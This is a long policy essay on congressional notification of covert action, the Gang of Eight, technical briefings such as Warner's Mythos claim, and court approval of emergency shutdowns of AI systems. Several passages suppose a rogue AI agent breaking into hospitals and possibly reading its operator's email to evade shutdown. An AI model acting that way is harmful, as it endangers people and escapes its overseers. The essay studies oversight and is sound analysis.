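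While the Clark Amendment barred covert US aid to the rebels in Angola, the Carter and Reagan administrations encouraged other countries to help them, according to Nedal and Schramm. After Congress lifted the restrictions in 1985, Reagan authorized nonlethal aid, at first telling only the Gang of Eight. He then authorized weapons. Lee Hamilton, who by then chaired the House intelligence committee, tried to block the aid until Congress had debated it in public, but the House voted him down, 229 to 186.

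Congress restricted spending on Nicaragua in stages. In December 1982 the House voted 411 to 0 to bar support for the contra rebels "for the purpose of overthrowing" the government. The administration said it only wanted to intercept weapons bound for El Salvador, and went on paying them. In July 1983 the House met in secret to discuss the operation, then voted 228 to 195 to end it. The Senate would not end it, so the two chambers agreed to cap funding at $24 million and forbid the CIA to make up any shortfall from its reserve.

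In April 1984 the Wall Street Journal reported that the CIA was behind the mining of Nicaraguan harbors. CIA director William Casey had mentioned the mines at committee hearings, but so briefly that the news surprised Barry Goldwater, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. The Senate condemned the mining 84 to 12. That October Congress banned the CIA, the Pentagon and any other intelligence agency from supporting the contras at all.

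White House staff got around the ban with money from foreign governments, private donors and eventually the Iran arms sales. According to the CIA's history, agency officers who knew of this tried to learn as little as possible about it, and some gave Congress answers that a court later found false or misleading. The committees asked repeatedly in 1985 and 1986 whether the government was behind the contras' weapons, and officials kept denying it. By October 1986 Congress had reversed its position, and $100 million in new aid to the contras became law that month.

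A funding ban can cut off a war that needs new money every few months, if the president obeys it. It would also work against a long campaign to sabotage a country's chip factories. But wiping a laboratory's servers may cost so little that Congress has no funding to cut.

Legislators have also used money to demand more covert action. In the 1980s Representative Charles Wilson, who wasn't on the intelligence committee, added $40 million to the program arming Afghan rebels, most of it for anti-aircraft guns that the CIA thought unsuitable. In 1995 Speaker Newt Gingrich inserted $18 million for a covert program to change the Iranian government's behavior. The news leaked before President Clinton signed the bill, and Iran's parliament set up a $20 million fund to counter it. After a frightening briefing about a foreign AI model, a committee might likewise press the president to act rashly.

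### Testing whether congressional attention matters

Individual cases can't show whether Congress restrains presidents in general, because the public hears about only some of them. Nedal and Schramm tried to measure this restraint using about 1.8 million House and Senate floor speeches from 1945 to 1991. They picked out the speeches that mentioned the CIA or intelligence work and used software to sort them into ten topics based on their wording. The largest topic was oversight of the intelligence agencies, and they used its estimated share of all floor speeches each year as their measure of attention.

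The study compared this measure with a list of known covert American attempts to change foreign governments from 1947 to 1989 and estimated how likely the United States was to start one against each country in each year. The estimates accounted for presidential approval, election years, divided government and, in one version, conditions in the target country, such as Soviet interference.

Years with more attention had fewer operations. The estimated chance of a new operation in a year at the 90th percentile for attention was less than a third of the chance in a year at the 10th percentile. Divided government made no significant difference. Formal rules do not explain the pattern well either, because covert operations were already declining before the Hughes-Ryan Amendment of 1974 and increased again in the 1980s, when both intelligence committees were in place.

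The statistics are less solid than 1.8 million speeches might suggest, because attention has only one value per year, which gives 43 observations. To address this, Nedal and Schramm also ran a version with one data point per year and got a similar result. The estimate is negative in all four of their main models, but it narrowly misses the usual 5 percent threshold for significance in the one that accounts for the target country.

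A correlation like this also can't rule out a common cause. The Vietnam War, for example, could have made legislators more talkative and presidents more cautious. Nedal and Schramm avoid strong causal claims from the numbers and rest their causal argument on declassified records of White House meetings. They also studied only Cold War attempts to change governments that are known to historians. Disabling a data center is cheaper and less conspicuous than toppling a government, so presidents may worry less about Congress when they consider it.

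The biggest limitation of Nedal and Schramm's results for judging the Gang of Eight is that floor speeches are public. They argue that attention restrains presidents largely because publicity, even from supporters, makes an operation hard to keep covert. Limiting notice to eight people is meant to prevent that publicity. The results support the idea that public attention from Congress restrains presidents, but they are weak evidence that a confidential briefing does.

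### Plans that nobody proposes

Legislators' objections may be most effective when officials expect them and drop the idea before anyone objects. Such cases leave no finding and no vote, so historians can find them only if somebody kept notes.

In July 1975, months before Congress passed any ban, Colby argued for giving the Angolan factions money and letting them buy their own weapons. "I'm scared of the Congress on this," he said. That September he told Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, that the United States was holding back "because we have to tip-toe through the tulips with Congress." He feared leaks and scandal at a time when six committees were entitled to hear about each operation. This fear made the intervention smaller and less direct but did not prevent it.

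Fear of Congress can also make officials more evasive. In April 1979 Carter's advisers discussed secret help for Afghan rebels and worried that one of the seven committees then entitled to be notified would leak it. They agreed to draft a finding but delay Carter's signature until Pakistan confirmed its support, which took nearly four months. In the meantime they could prepare without telling anyone in Congress.

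A defender of the current system can fairly say that the public record understates how often it works. Critics reply that officials find Congress a convenient excuse for not acting. Scowcroft had other reasons not to back the Panamanian coup, and the coup's leaders had turned down the CIA's help. Minutes of private meetings are better evidence than officials' later television statements, but the minutes for recent operations are still secret.

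For notification to restrain officials, they also have to expect to be questioned. If they can stop a runaway model with a Commerce Department letter, or have the military launch a cyberattack on a cluster and report it afterwards, they have less reason to worry about the intelligence committees while they are still deciding.

### The president's party and the new Congress

Members of the president's party have sometimes been his most effective critics. Goldwater was a conservative Republican who generally supported Reagan's policy in Central America, which made his anger over the mines hard to dismiss. Feinstein, a Democrat who usually supported the CIA, clashed with the Obama administration in 2010 over notice of covert action. In March 2014, on the Senate floor, she accused the CIA of searching computers her staff were using to investigate the agency's interrogations. The CIA's inspector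 general later confirmed that its officers had improperly accessed the staff's files.

The speeches Nedal and Schramm analyzed show some party loyalty. Republicans were less likely to talk about intelligence when a Republican was president. But they were no more likely than Democrats to do so under a Democratic president, and liberals in both parties spoke up more than conservatives. Nedal and Schramm expect party to matter more today. In 2018 the House intelligence committee voted along party lines to use its disclosure procedure to release a Republican memo attacking the FBI's surveillance of a former Trump campaign adviser, and Trump approved the release. The committee later voted to release the Democrats' rebuttal, but Trump initially blocked it.

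*What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers when the 120th Congress begins in January 2027. They will then hold the four more powerful seats in the Gang of Eight: the Speaker, the Senate majority leader and the chairs of the two intelligence committees, who receive the signed findings. Their majorities will also be able to call hearings, issue subpoenas, vote to disclose information and write the first draft of the annual intelligence bill.

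A chair who receives a restricted finding will face the same limits on sharing it as before. Democrats also won't be able to override a veto without many Republican votes, and Trump said before the election that he would become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost. The Democrats' best chance of banning an operation would be to put the ban in a large spending bill that he needs. Congress passed the Angola ban and the first restriction on aid to the contras this way.

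The new majority may have more influence over powers that Trump doesn't have yet. Giella describes the bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the homeland security secretary, the commerce secretary and the Director of National Intelligence step in when an AI system is causing harm. If Congress takes up the bill next year, Democrats could require officials to notify the intelligence committees as a condition of using that power.

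## Whether briefed legislators can test technical claims

On July 17, 2003, the directors of the CIA and the NSA briefed the leaders of the two intelligence committees on the warrantless surveillance program. Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter the same day. In the letter, which Media Matters (2006) quotes, he described himself as "neither a technician nor an attorney." He could not consult staff or a lawyer, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse" what he had heard.

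The digital rights group EFF quotes the journalist James Risen, who found no evidence that Cheney ever replied to Rockefeller's letter. After Rockefeller released the letter in December 2005, the committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, said it "puzzled" him. According to The Washington Times (2005), Roberts disputed that Rockefeller had been deeply concerned at the time and thought a senator had plenty of ways to pressure the executive branch.

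Roberts had a point about pressure, but pressure would not have helped Rockefeller find out whether the program worked as the briefers described. The Justice Department lawyers who found John Yoo's errors could compare his opinion with what the NSA was doing, but Rockefeller had no lawyer to help him and could not make that comparison.

### What a restricted briefing leaves out

In a restricted briefing, legislators usually just listen to officials. By custom they bring no staff, keep no notes and cannot describe the problem to an outside expert afterwards. The officials typically come from the agency that wants to act, so the same people describe the threat, propose the response and answer questions about both. Experts at another agency may be unable to help, because the president can withhold the information from them too, as George W. Bush did with most of the Justice Department.

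The Bush administration argued that it had briefed the Gang of Eight on the surveillance more than twelve times, giving members the chance to raise concerns, according to the Belfer Center's *Confrontation or Collaboration*. But repeated briefings from the same officials don't give members an independent source for checking what they are told. Tom Daschle, who attended some of the briefings as the Senate's Democratic leader, later complained of "omissions of consequence," Media Matters reported.

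Legislators may be able to object to these conditions more than they have. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* cites a Congressional Research Service finding that the ban on consulting colleagues and staff seems to be a convention rather than a binding rule. According to the Congressional Research Service, one or two senior staff members sometimes sat in on such briefings before the intelligence committees existed. A committee chair could therefore ask to bring a cleared engineer. The administration might refuse because every extra person could leak, but one engineer for each of the four committee leaders would be a small addition to the dozens of officials who usually know such a secret.

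A legislator with several sources can still be unsure about a technical claim. In the Washington Examiner's *Mark Warner concerned remnants of Chinese Salt Typhoon hack ‘still inside’ government*, Senator Mark Warner said he had received conflicting information about a Chinese hacking campaign. Some officials had seen no recent evidence of the hackers taking data, and others disagreed. Warner could not settle the question himself, but he knew that the experts were divided.

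### Iraq's aluminum tubes

In the fall of 2002, Congress had to decide whether to authorize war with Iraq. Senators on the intelligence committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint written judgment by the intelligence agencies, and received one of more than 90 pages at the start of October. The case that Iraq was building a nuclear weapon rested partly on its attempts to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes. Most agencies believed Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to enrich it, and counted the attempts as part of the "compelling evidence" that Iraq was restarting its enrichment program.

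The Department of Energy disagreed about the tubes. Its laboratories employed the government's leading centrifuge experts, who thought the tubes were poorly suited to enriching uranium. Iraq had used very similar tubes in artillery rockets. The department still accepted, on other evidence, that Iraq was restarting its nuclear program. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with the Energy experts about the tubes and also doubted the rest of the nuclear case. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that the tubes were for rockets.

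Legislators could have seen a warning sign without understanding metallurgy, because the department that knew most about centrifuges doubted that the tubes were centrifuge parts. The classified summary mentioned this dissent, but the detailed reasons came later in the text. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of House members had signed in to read past the five-page summary, according to the aides who looked after the document. Others may have relied on briefings or staff. The public version mentioned that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but it did not name the department. Congress authorized the war less than two weeks after receiving the estimate.

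These legislators had a written text, cleared staff and a recorded dissent, and most of them apparently still didn't look closely. A legislator in a restricted briefing on an AI threat may have none of those things. The president doesn't have to include evidence in the finding, and an agency that disagrees may not be at the briefing.

### Warner's claim about Mythos

On June 11, 2026, the day before the Commerce Department's order against two Anthropic models, Warner told an open Senate hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who runs both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command. Warner, one of the Gang of Eight, was arguing for mandatory testing of advanced AI models before release, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened*.

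The witnesses at the hearing were unlikely to correct Warner. The Senate Banking Committee's hearing notice, *AI and the American Dream* (2026), lists a lawyer for a technology trade association and three researchers from outside the government. The Economist then quoted Warner's remark in an article about the order, and social media users turned it into a claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, said that reading the quote literally would be a mistake and that he should have added caveats. He thought the result must have depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions.

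On June 23 an unnamed US official gave the Associated Press a more modest account. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, reports that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the systems together. The model had identified certain vulnerabilities within hours, but was not necessarily able to exploit them in that time. A vulnerability is a flaw that might let an attacker in. Turning it into a working attack can take minutes or weeks, and other defenses may still stop the attack.

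A US official, possibly the same one, also told Joshi that Warner had misunderstood Rudd. According to the official's account, reported in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), the work was part of a red-team exercise, an authorized attempt to break into one's own networks to find weaknesses. Joshi added that Rudd did use the "hours, not weeks" wording.

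### Where the error may have arisen

Warner certainly made the statement in public and attributed it to Rudd. The joint test and how quickly the model found flaws are less certain, because those details come from anonymous officials. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, notes that the Associated Press account relies on a single anonymous official. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment to the news agency. The public still doesn't know how many systems the testers examined, how much access they gave the model at the start, or whether it got into any system.

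The claim that Warner made the mistake is an inference, or at best one official's version of a conversation between two other people. Warner may have heard "found flaws in" and remembered "broke into," or Rudd may have said "broke into." At Rudd's confirmation hearing in January, the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026) heard about his career in infantry and special operations commands, so he was presumably passing on what technical staff had told him. Warner made his fortune in telecommunications and follows technology more closely than most senators, so it is unwise to assume the mistake was his.

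It's also possible that Warner was roughly right and officials downplayed the test after his remark spread. Red teams normally try to break in, and the official who spoke to the Associated Press did not rule out that the model had exploited the flaws later. A misunderstanding somewhere between the testers and the hearing seems more likely, but the evidence doesn't show who was responsible.

The test also probably involved an older model than the ones the government restricted. The agencies had access through Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organizations early use of its models for defense. Glasswing began in April with Mythos Preview, and Anthropic released Mythos 5 only two days before Warner spoke.

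The correction took twelve days and came only because Warner had spoken in public. If he had heard the same claim in a Gang of Eight briefing, he would have had to keep it secret, and no journalist could have asked an official about it. He might still have believed it if the president later proposed sabotaging a foreign laboratory that had a similar model.

### Whom Congress could ask

Warner's later questions were much more precise than the remark in June, which shows how much a legislator can do with time and open discussion. On August 4, he and four other Democratic senators sent the administration nine questions about its treatment of AI models, published in the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). They asked how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak or a fixable vulnerability from a capability that creates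 unacceptable risk, whether independent experts could take part in testing, and how a company could submit technical evidence in its own defense.

Each intelligence committee has cleared staff who can study documents and question analysts, but staff can't help with a briefing they don't know about. In the late 1990s the Senate committee also set up a Technical Advisory Group of cleared outside experts, which warned that the NSA was falling behind changes in communications technology. A similar group could advise on AI in an emergency if its members already had clearances.

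Congress once had an agency that could test technical claims, the Office of Technology Assessment. In 1984 it published a study of space-based missile defense by the physicist Ashton Carter, later secretary of defense, who had seen classified research on the subject. Carter concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defense was too remote a prospect to base policy on. The Pentagon asked the office to withdraw the study, but the office refused after outside experts reviewed it. Congress cut off the office's funding in 1995 but never repealed the law that created it, so Congress could revive the office by funding it again.

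The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, has had a dedicated science and technology team since 2019. The office could assess how well the Commerce Department tests models. It would be less useful for checking a covert action, because intelligence agencies generally keep its auditors away from their collection operations and analysis, and its reviews usually take months.

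Legislators disagree about how much they need to learn themselves. Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI, and Representative Ted Lieu has privately suggested one to House Democratic leaders. One senior Democrat on another committee told Axios that it would be "a waste" for staff to learn extensively about AI if such a panel could do it for them (Solender 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the think tank Center for American Progress calls for a joint committee to address the danger of AI systems automating AI research. Under the present statute, members of a new committee would have no right to see a restricted finding, and their staff could help the Gang of Eight only if the eight were allowed to consult them.

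Even the eight may know little about how the government tests models. In September, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer asked for a classified briefing for all senators on the administration's testing framework, which he said was not public, according to *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026). He may already have known the answers and wanted his colleagues to hear them, but the request would be odd if officials brief the leadership thoroughly.

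Independent evaluators could give legislators a second source on what a model can do. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. These groups could tell a legislator whether a claimed ability is plausible and whether older models have it too. But they depend on the companies for access, and would probably know nothing about a test on classified networks.

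Better expertise should also help Congress recognize a real threat. International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026) describes a House intelligence committee report warning that a "failure of imagination" about AI could lead to a disaster comparable to September 11. Ben Buchanan of Johns Hopkins University told the committee that before those attacks the government had failed to take seriously a threat that did not fit its existing categories. Legislators who distrust alarming claims because they draw only on the aluminum tubes case could repeat that mistake.

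### Questions for a briefed member

A legislator with no technical training can ask all the questions below in a short briefing. Warner's claim illustrates what a legislator would learn by asking them.

| Question | Answer for the Mythos claim, as far as the public knows |
|---|---|
| 1. Did the system find a flaw, use it to get in, or do damage? | It found certain flaws within hours. Officials have not disclosed whether it got in |
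| 2. Who saw this happen, and can I talk to them? | Warner cited Rudd. The people who ran the test are not public |
| 3. Did it start outside the network, or did someone give it access? | The test was on internal networks. The starting access is not public |
| 4. How much did people and other tools help? | Unknown. Joshi assumed that other tools were involved |
| 5. How many systems did you test, and how did you choose them? | Warner said "almost all," but no count is public |
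| 6. Which version of the model was it? | Probably Mythos Preview, not Mythos 5 |
| 7. Could an older model or a skilled person have done the same? | Officials have published no comparison |
| 8. Who in the government disagrees, and why? | No agency has dissented publicly, but an official disputes Warner's account |
| 9. Has anyone outside the original team repeated the result? | Nobody has said so |
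| 10. Would the proposed action remove the danger, and is there a milder way? | Restricting the model leaves the flaws in place. Repairing the systems would fix them |

Asking the first question would probably have prevented most of the confusion. Rudd, or an aide who had seen the results, could have answered it in a sentence.

On the fourth question, Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* cites a Financial Times report that about half a dozen Anthropic employees were working inside the NSA. Nothing public connects them to this test, but a member should want to know whether the model's developers were guiding the model, because an agent that attacks networks without help is a different threat from a tool that makes an expert team faster.

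For the seventh, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives wrote to the government in June that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good." They opposed the Commerce Department's order and were judging the models in general, not the classified test. Still, if they were right, taking away one model would have protected the government's systems only until an attacker tried another.

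The ninth question became harder to answer after the order. Defense One reports that parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5. It also cites Joshi's official as saying the agency's red teams could no longer use Mythos at all. The NSA may still have had access to earlier versions under other arrangements. A legislator who wanted the agency to repeat the test would have had to ask for an exception to the government's restriction.

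A member can ask good questions and still not know whether the answers are true. Officials could have answered all ten questions about the aluminum tubes in good faith and been wrong on several, but the eighth would have led the member to the Department of Energy. If the briefers won't let him speak to a dissenter or to someone who ran the test, he can ask for written answers, which the full committee can compare with what officials say later. Judges who hear secret applications from the government also struggle with technical claims, but they can refuse to approve an application until they understand it.

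## Approval by a secret court instead of notice to legislators

The government normally needs approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) to tap the phone of a suspected foreign spy inside the United States. Congress created the court in 1978, and the Chief Justice picks its eleven members from among the federal district judges. They work in secret and usually hear only from the government, much like the legislators in a Gang of Eight briefing. But if a judge refuses approval, the surveillance is illegal, whereas a covert action stays lawful even if all eight legislators object.

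### From a draft application to an order

The Justice Department has to submit a draft application at least seven days before it wants a decision. The court's staff attorneys review the draft. If the judge has doubts, the department may add facts, narrow the request or drop it.

The attorney general must approve the final application. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), a federal officer must swear to the facts, describe the target, and state what communications the government wants to collect and for how long. The officer must also propose rules limiting what the government keeps about Americans. Since 2024, the application has also had to include anything the applicant knows that might clear the target, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026).

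One judge then decides without hearing from the target. The judge must find probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent and is using, or about to use, the phone or account in question. Probable cause, which is also the standard for an ordinary search warrant, means roughly a fair probability, well short of proof. The judge can change the order, for example by removing an account, shortening the period or requiring reports.

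A surveillance order against an American lasts at most 90 days. To continue, the government has to apply again, usually to the same judge, and summarize what the surveillance has produced. A president, by contrast, can keep renewing a decision to notify only the Gang of Eight without anyone else's agreement.

### Acting first and applying within seven days

In an emergency, the attorney general can approve surveillance without a court order if he reasonably believes that there is no time to get one and that the facts would justify it. He has to inform a judge at the time and apply to the court within seven days. Congress set the deadline at 24 hours in 1978, then extended it to 72 hours after the September 11 attacks and to seven days in 2008.

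If the judge refuses, the surveillance must stop. The government cannot use the results in court and generally cannot use what it learned about Americans at all unless the attorney general finds a threat of death or serious injury. The judge must also have the government notify any American named in the application, though officials can ask to postpone the notice and eventually to drop it.

This rule is stricter than the one for covert action without advance notice. Congress gave the attorney general a fixed number of days, instead of "a timely fashion," to apply to a court that can refuse him. But the law has exceptions. For example, the president can act through the attorney general for up to a year without a court order if the target is a communications line that only foreign powers use. The surveillance program that President George W. Bush approved in 2001 bypassed the court.

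### How often the judges say no

The table's figures for wiretaps and physical searches come from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. The Department of Justice (2026) reprinted the 2025 figures in its annual report to Congress.

| Proposed applications | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 308 | 257 |
| Granted as proposed | 228 | 157 |
| Modified | 64 | 82 |
| Denied in part | 15 | 15 |
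| Denied in full | 0 | 3 |

One 2024 application was still undecided at the end of the year. The judges changed or refused about 26 percent of the other 2024 applications and 39 percent of the 2025 applications.

The Justice Department's count for 2025 makes the court look far more compliant. The department filed 254 final applications, 250 of them for electronic surveillance. The court approved all 250 and modified only eight. The department leaves out changes that judges forced at the draft stage. The court administrators include those changes, and they also count a draft as denied if the government drops it after learning that the judge would refuse it.

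This difference makes long-term comparisons unreliable. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court refused 26 applications in full and 50 in part in 2017, compared with 21 in the roughly four decades before Donald Trump took office. The court may have become stricter, but for most of those decades nobody published the number of withdrawn drafts.

Critics, including many House Republicans, have called the court a "rubber stamp," The Record reports. A high approval rate is weak evidence for that, because government lawyers know what the judges want and have little reason to file an application that will fail. Judges also refuse very few applications for ordinary criminal wiretaps. The 39 percent figure isn't strong evidence of tough scrutiny, since a new reporting requirement counts as a modification. The figures also don't show whether the sworn facts were true.

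The court does sometimes refuse requests on legal grounds. In a January 2025 opinion released by ODNI (2025), a judge rejected a surveillance technique because the government's plan for it did not meet the statute's requirements.

### What the judges were not told

Section 702, which Congress added to the surveillance law in 2008, let the NSA collect foreigners' communications from American companies without a separate order for each target. The court instead reviewed the general procedures about once a year, so the judges depended on the NSA to describe its own technology.

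In May 2011 the government told the court that part of this description was wrong. When the NSA intercepted internet traffic in transit, it sometimes picked up bundles of messages, including some from people who had nothing to do with a target. In October, Judge John Bates concluded that the agency was acquiring tens of thousands of purely domestic communications a year. He noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had admitted a substantial misrepresentation about a major collection program. He ruled that the agency's handling of the bundles violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment, and gave the government 30 days to fix the problem or stop. The government changed the procedures, and he approved them in November.

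Unlike Jay Rockefeller, who wrote to Dick Cheney to object to the earlier program, Bates could enforce his objection. But the court had approved the collection since 2008 without knowing what it included, and it found out because the NSA told it.

The applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former Trump campaign adviser, misstated or omitted ordinary facts. Four different judges of the court each approved one application between October 2016 and June 2017. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors or omissions in the four applications. The FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved contact of the CIA and that he had told the CIA about meetings with Russian intelligence officers. An FBI lawyer had altered an email to say that Page was "not a source." The FBI also kept relying on a dossier after one of the dossier's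 main sources had contradicted parts of it.

Horowitz found no documents or testimony showing that political bias had led the FBI to seek the surveillance, but he did not get a satisfactory explanation for the errors. The department later conceded that at least the last two applications had lacked probable cause. Horowitz also checked a sample of 29 other applications. The FBI could produce supporting files for 25 of them, and he found apparent errors or unsupported facts in all 25, although the FBI maintained that very few mattered.

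The four judges could not catch the omissions because they saw only what the FBI gave them, while Horowitz could read the bureau's files and interview its agents. A judge deciding whether to shut down a data center would also have no way of knowing if officials left out, say, a test showing that older models could do the same thing.

### Outside advisers and companies that fight back

Under a law Congress passed in 2015, the court must appoint an outside adviser, called an *amicus curiae*, when a case raises a new or significant question of law, unless it finds this inappropriate. An adviser may argue for privacy and civil liberties or explain the technology. In 2024 the judges made seven appointments, involving five people.

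In 2025 the court appointed advisers to assess the legal theories behind a plan to use section 702 against drug trafficking, according to ODNI. It approved the government's use of the plan on April 9. But applications such as those against Page raise no new legal question, so advisers usually don't see them. Advisers also have no right to appeal.

A company that receives an order knows about it and has something at stake, so it has more reason to fight, and it can win even in secret. In 2008 Yahoo challenged the government's demands for its users' data before the secret court and lost, then lost its appeal to the review court. In 2022 the secret court ruled that another company was not the kind of communications provider that section 702 covered, and the review court agreed the next year. The New York Times later reported that the company ran a data center. Congress responded in 2024 by extending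 the definition to almost any service provider with access to equipment that stores or carries communications.

### The court and section 702 in late 2026

Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026. The court still operates, and collection continues because the judges approved another year of it in March. That approval ends on March 17, 2027, according to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026). If Congress does nothing, the government will generally need an individual order for each target after that date.

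The March opinion is still secret. According to Mother Jones' *Congress Is in Chaos Over a Surveillance Law* (2026), the court found that intelligence agencies had used "filtering tools" to sort through the data in a way that evaded the rules for searching it. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that wants stricter limits, cites press reports that the FBI kept using such a tool after the Justice Department shut down a similar one. Senator Ron Wyden told colleagues that the administration had not fixed the problems and was considering an appeal instead.

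Since 2024, the government has had 180 days to review each important FISA court opinion for release. Baratta (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* that the deadline for one opinion had passed almost two weeks earlier. Laperruque (2026) argues in *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* that the administration is breaking the law to hide its misconduct. On November 24, the privacy group EPIC sued for the opinion.

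Supporters want to renew section 702 before the new Congress arrives. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reports that Senator Mike Rounds described a plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. Jim Himes, in line to chair the House intelligence committee, also wants to act now because he expects the next Congress to pass "a very different 702." Wyden and other critics want to require a warrant before officials search the data for information about Americans.

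In early June, according to the Congressional Research Service, two Republican committee chairs, Tom Cotton and Chuck Grassley, urged Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have an executive order drafted, "if necessary," authorizing surveillance to fill the gap left by the expiry. A court can stop a president only if he brings the case to it, either by choice or because a company refuses to cooperate until he does.

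### What a court would need to approve a shutdown

The FISC cannot approve the shutdown of an AI system today. A lawyer might argue that a raid on a server counts as a physical search, because the law defines that term broadly enough to include seizing property or altering information. But a significant purpose of the search must be to collect foreign intelligence, and the target must be a foreign power or its agent, which a runaway model on rented servers in Ohio is not.

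Congress would first have to write a standard for danger. It could require probable cause to believe that a particular system is causing, or within days will cause, death or serious damage to essential services, that its operator cannot or will not stop it, and that no milder step would work. A judge could apply this standard to the agent that broke into hospitals, since stolen passwords and disguised payments are ordinary evidence. It would be much harder to apply to a model that has done nothing yet, because probable cause suits claims about past or present conduct, not predictions from warning signs that experts still dispute. For such cases, Congress could at least require officials to give the judge their raw test results and a comparison with models already in use.

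The judge would also need an adviser who understands AI. Current law allows technical advisers, but an emergency court would need some who already have clearances, with someone on call at night. They should be able to rerun a test instead of only reading about it. Many of the best candidates work for AI companies or invest in them, so the court would have to check for conflicts of interest, particularly when the target competes with one of those companies.

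The company should have a right to be heard. If it has lost control of the agent without knowing, its engineers may be the most useful witnesses. But if it is helping the agent, or the agent reads its email, a warning could ruin the operation. The judge could require a hearing before the shutdown, or within two days after it if the government shows such a risk. If the seven-day limit for emergency wiretaps had applied to the June 2026 order against Anthropic, the government would have had to apply to a court by June 19, a week before it began to relax the restrictions. But seven days is a long time for a service with millions of users to be offline.

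A shutdown that the judge later refuses to approve is difficult to remedy. He can forbid officials to use what they heard on a wiretap, but ordering them to turn a data center back on doesn't undo the three days when a hospital could not reach its records. Congress could limit emergency action to reversible steps, such as disconnecting the machines and keeping an encrypted copy of the weights. It could forbid deletion until the judge has ruled, and require the government to compensate the owner and other tenants if he refuses approval. The rule about notifying Americans after a refused wiretap would need to be firmer for shutdowns, so that the owner knows he has a claim.

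### Sealed warrants and restraining orders

Ordinary federal judges can already approve some of these actions in secret. To seize a server, the FBI asks a magistrate judge for a warrant, showing probable cause that the server contains evidence of a crime or was used to commit one. The judge can seal the papers and, if necessary, decide by telephone at night.

Judges have issued warrants that let the government change private computers remotely. In April 2021 a court in Texas allowed the FBI to delete hackers' programs from hundreds of American mail servers without asking the owners first. The Justice Department announced the operation within days. In January 2025 it announced that the FBI had used warrants to remove Chinese malware from more than 4,000 computers. Deleting copies of a rogue AI agent would be similar, but those warrants covered small programs with no legitimate use, and a model's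 weights may be worth billions of dollars to their owner.

A temporary restraining order is the civil alternative. The government sues, and the judge can order the operator to stop before the operator knows about the case. To get the order, the government must use sworn facts to show clearly that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before the operator could be heard, and its lawyer must explain why notice should not be required. The order expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it, and the operator can ask the judge to lift it on two days' notice to the government. In 2011 the government obtained such an order against Coreflood, a network of infected computers used to steal banking passwords, and sent the infected machines a command to stop the malware.

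The government needs a law to sue under. In the Coreflood case it used the laws against fraud and illegal interception, which might also cover the agent that broke into the hospitals. If a laboratory has built something frightening but broken no law, the government may have no grounds to sue.

One-sided orders go wrong in ordinary courts too. In 2014 Microsoft persuaded a federal judge in Nevada to give it control of web domains belonging to No-IP, a small internet company whose service some criminals were using. Microsoft meant to block only the criminals, but its systems could not handle the traffic, and millions of legitimate addresses stopped working. No-IP, which had received no warning, complained loudly, and Microsoft returned the domains within days.

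### Objections to each route

The FISC's members are ordinary judges with no special training in AI, which weakens any objection from intelligence officials that ordinary judges are the wrong people to handle secrets and know nothing about AI. The FISC does have better facilities for classified papers and a panel of cleared advisers, but Congress could make both available to other courts. A more serious worry is that the government can choose where it applies for a warrant and may pick a sympathetic judge. Assigning applications at random within a fixed group of judges would largely prevent this.

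Defendants can get a remedy too late, or win on the law and gain nothing. ACLU's *Section 702 Memorandum and Order* describes a case in which a federal judge held that the FBI's searches of section 702 data had violated the Fourth Amendment, but let prosecutors keep the evidence. The defendant, Agron Hasbajrami, was arrested in 2011, and the ruling became public in 2025. Still, it took a trial court with a defense lawyer to reach a conclusion that the government had good reason to avoid. A data center operator could reach such a court much sooner, because he can challenge a restraining order in the week he receives it.

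A secret court could make a bad decision look respectable. Officials who obtained a judge's signature with a misleading application could tell critics that the matter was settled, as happened for a time with the surveillance of Page. But the application is a sworn statement that investigators can compare with the files, whereas nobody swears to the facts in a briefing of the Gang of Eight. After Horowitz's report, the court barred officials under disciplinary review over the Page applications from preparing new ones.

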